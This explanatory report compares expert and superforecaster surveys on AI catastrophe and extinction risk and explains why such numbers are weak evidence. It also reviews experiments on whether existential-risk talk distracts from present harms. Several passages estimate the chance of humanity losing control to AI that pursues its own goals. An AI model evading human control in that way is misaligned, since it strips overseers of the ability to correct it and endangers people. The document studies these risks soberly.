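The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to survey the same people repeatedly. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events over short periods. *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, and people working in industry or at policy think tanks.

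The panel's ninth survey, on harm from AI, ran in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a question about whether an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031.

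Forecasters most often expected the cause to be either an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure or a cyberattack. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. However, fifty deaths is a low threshold for a national emergency. A faulty control system at a single chemical plant could kill that many people, so the 62% is not an estimate of the chance of a long blackout.

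The panel also estimated the chance of a much larger AI-related catastrophe, one that kills over a tenth of humanity within a five-year span. The medians for experts were:

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Much of the disagreement about danger may therefore be about how capable AI will become. The institute's summary mostly gives medians, which don't show the spread of opinion. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's first report, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

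### Extinction and loss of control

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. Its fourth survey was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The median had been 5% a year earlier.

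AI Impacts used three versions of the question. Of the 1,489 researchers who answered across all three, 51% gave a chance of at least 10% and 26% gave a chance of at least 25%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that answers from 1,321 researchers in an earlier round ranged from 0% to 100%.

These figures cover more than extinction. An answer of 30% could come from someone who expects everyone to die or from someone who expects people to survive but lose all influence over their future. Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asked respondents for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One named the belief that the risk comes from rogue AI rather than from slowly accumulating harms, and another named the tendency to rule out catastrophe as impossible.

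*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covered a shorter period, from late 2025 to late 2030. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The 272 participants rated only risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The highest level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or the global collapse of democracy.

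On average, the experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies did nothing new, and a 12% chance with practical, cost-effective countermeasures. The estimate for AI pursuing its own goals, the category closest to loss of control, fell from about 17% to 9%. The 95% confidence interval for the 21% figure, 15.1% to 27.5%, shows the precision of the average. Individual estimates varied much more widely, and Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

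The Delphi estimates are hard to reconcile with LEAP's. LEAP's experts implied a 16% chance, by 2031, of an event with at least 50 deaths from any AI cause. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability to catastrophic harm from a single category of risk, by an earlier date. Definitions explain part of the gap, because the Delphi scale included damage to rights and democracy, and its participants may have counted losses that build up over several years. The Delphi figures are also means, which a few very high answers can raise. Even so, a government's view of the next five years could be very different depending on which study it relied on.

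The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no comparable figure because it reviews published research and did not poll its contributors. In it, Bengio and colleagues describe experts as divided over how likely loss of control is.

### Questions about infrastructure

Few published estimates concern infrastructure directly. AI Impacts' extinction question does not mention it, and the Delphi study grouped malware with biological weapons. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* reports that the study's catastrophic level included the collapse of infrastructure across a continent. But an expert could have chosen that level because of deaths or financial losses, so the 21% is not an estimate of the chance of such a collapse.

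The Delphi experts also named information, finance and national security as the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, shows that the study grouped utilities with shops, wholesalers and transport companies, so the ranking has no separate result for electricity or water.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative posed a much more direct question in *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025). It asked 67 forecasters whether such an attack would significantly disrupt critical national infrastructure in any G20 country before 1 July 2026. The question stayed open until the deadline, which suggests that nobody had established a clear case by then, since a clear case would normally have settled it early. The question excluded attacks by criminals and by AI agents acting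 without instructions, and a "yes" required investigators to identify both the attacker and AI's part in the attack. As the ConnectWise case showed, AI's part can be difficult to identify even when the attacker is known.

LEAP's cybercrime forecasts cover financial losses rather than disrupted services. The median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to grow from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress, or $70 billion with rapid progress. Much of that is fraud, which can ruin victims without interrupting any service.

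None of these results gives a probability for the botnet that Amodei warned could be 6 to 12 months away.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, they forecast threats including AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organisers, says experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while superforecasters put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

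Either group could have been wrong. Experts know the technology, but people who already worry about a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it. Superforecasters have proved their skill, but they did so on short-term questions, such as elections, where they learned within a year or two whether they were right.

By 2025, the organisers could check 38 of the 172 questions, and the forecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Across four AI tests, including the Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability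 of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate individuals were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks than the others. These results therefore don't show that the experts are also right about extinction. Forecasters' underestimates of AI's mathematical ability are a reason to expect stronger systems sooner, and LEAP's forecasts link faster progress to greater danger. But the underestimates are not evidence about how well a power company would cope with those systems.

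Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. That is a reason to prefer a panel's median to the opinion of one prominent expert, at least for questions about the near future.

### Why the numbers are weak evidence

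#### Who answers

AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. Suppose that 51% of those who replied put the risk at 10% or more, as in the pooled result. If everyone who did not reply put it below 10%, the share of all those invited who put it at 10% or more would be about 5%. If they all put it at 10% or more, the share would be about 95%. Both extremes are implausible, but the true share cannot be worked out from the response rate alone. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

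Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people have underestimated how robust its methods are because of misunderstandings. Her team did at least draw its sample from a defined list of authors, whereas Saeri and colleagues recruited partly through a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers for a study of AI risks may be more worried than other experts.

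Interviews are even more selective. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI laboratories, one of whom put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Palisade Research, which organised the series, found the participants through its own contacts and said the group was not representative.

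#### How the question is worded

In the fourth AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead what year it would become possible to automate every occupation, they gave 2098. The two questions differ in detail, but those differences don't obviously explain a 56-year gap.

Questions about harm are sensitive in the same way. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the previous round, which had 2,778 participants. Some estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second scenario cannot be more likely than the first.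 Mentioning a specific cause may have made the danger easier to imagine.

LEAP asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed each of several scenarios. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid one. The institute that runs LEAP first misreported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after readers objected. The two differ because an expert who was certain that progress would be slow could still expect some colleagues to judge it differently.

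#### No track record

Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of human extinction the way they can check weather forecasts. If a forecaster predicts a 10% chance of rain on 100 different days, it should rain on about ten of them. Karger cautioned that researchers do not know how to elicit good forecasts of events like extinction.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts cannot list all the catastrophes to which they should assign probabilities. People tend to imagine future disasters that resemble past ones. A panel may therefore carefully estimate the probability of a cyberattack on a power grid but give no estimate for the disaster that actually happens.

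Agreement among AI models does not help either. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and the resulting estimate matched the researchers' latest median of 10%. The models had probably learned partly from published surveys, so counting their answers as additional opinions would count some of the same experts twice.

### What the surveys can show

Surveys are good evidence that experts disagree, and that arguing does not easily bring them to agreement. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people with opposing views. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, gives the concerned group's estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 as 20% and the sceptical group's as 0.12%. The gap shows that well-informed people can hold both views, but it does not measure opinion in general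 because the organisers chose people who disagreed.

The surveys bear on the dispute over how much evidence a government should demand before it acts. Officials cannot treat an estimate of 10% like the measured failure rate of a pump. But the surveys make it hard to argue that only a few eccentrics take catastrophe seriously, or that experts agree it is coming. Forecasts can also suggest where to look for better evidence. Since LEAP's forecasters most often expected infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, regulators could start by asking utilities where they have already installed AI.

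### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Critics of these warnings argue that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, and that this suits the companies responsible. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of that claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines about either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while others, the control group, saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

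Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. People in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, with 3,000 people, the catastrophe headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests (*p* = 0.051). There was no such effect in the third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people.

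This is fairly good evidence against the idea that fear of one danger displaces fear of another. It is weaker evidence about lasting effects, because five headlines are few compared with years of news coverage. The immediate harms in the study were also mostly bias, misinformation and job losses, so it did not test whether people would worry less about overloaded courts or failing payment systems.

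*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, political agendas or regulators' attention, so the charge against institutions remains untested. Even if citizens can worry about two risks at once, a ministry has a limited budget, and funding work on one could leave less for the other.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, and questions several of its steps. For example, the release of ChatGPT could have caused both the fear of existential risk and the rush of investment in AI that critics blame on talk of that risk. More investment also would not necessarily make anyone neglect present harms. The paper accepts that technology executives who oppose regulation and offer to regulate themselves could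 distract from those harms. Researchers could test whether warnings of existential risk have done so by comparing the grants, staff and parliamentary time that went to each kind of harm before and after the warnings became prominent.
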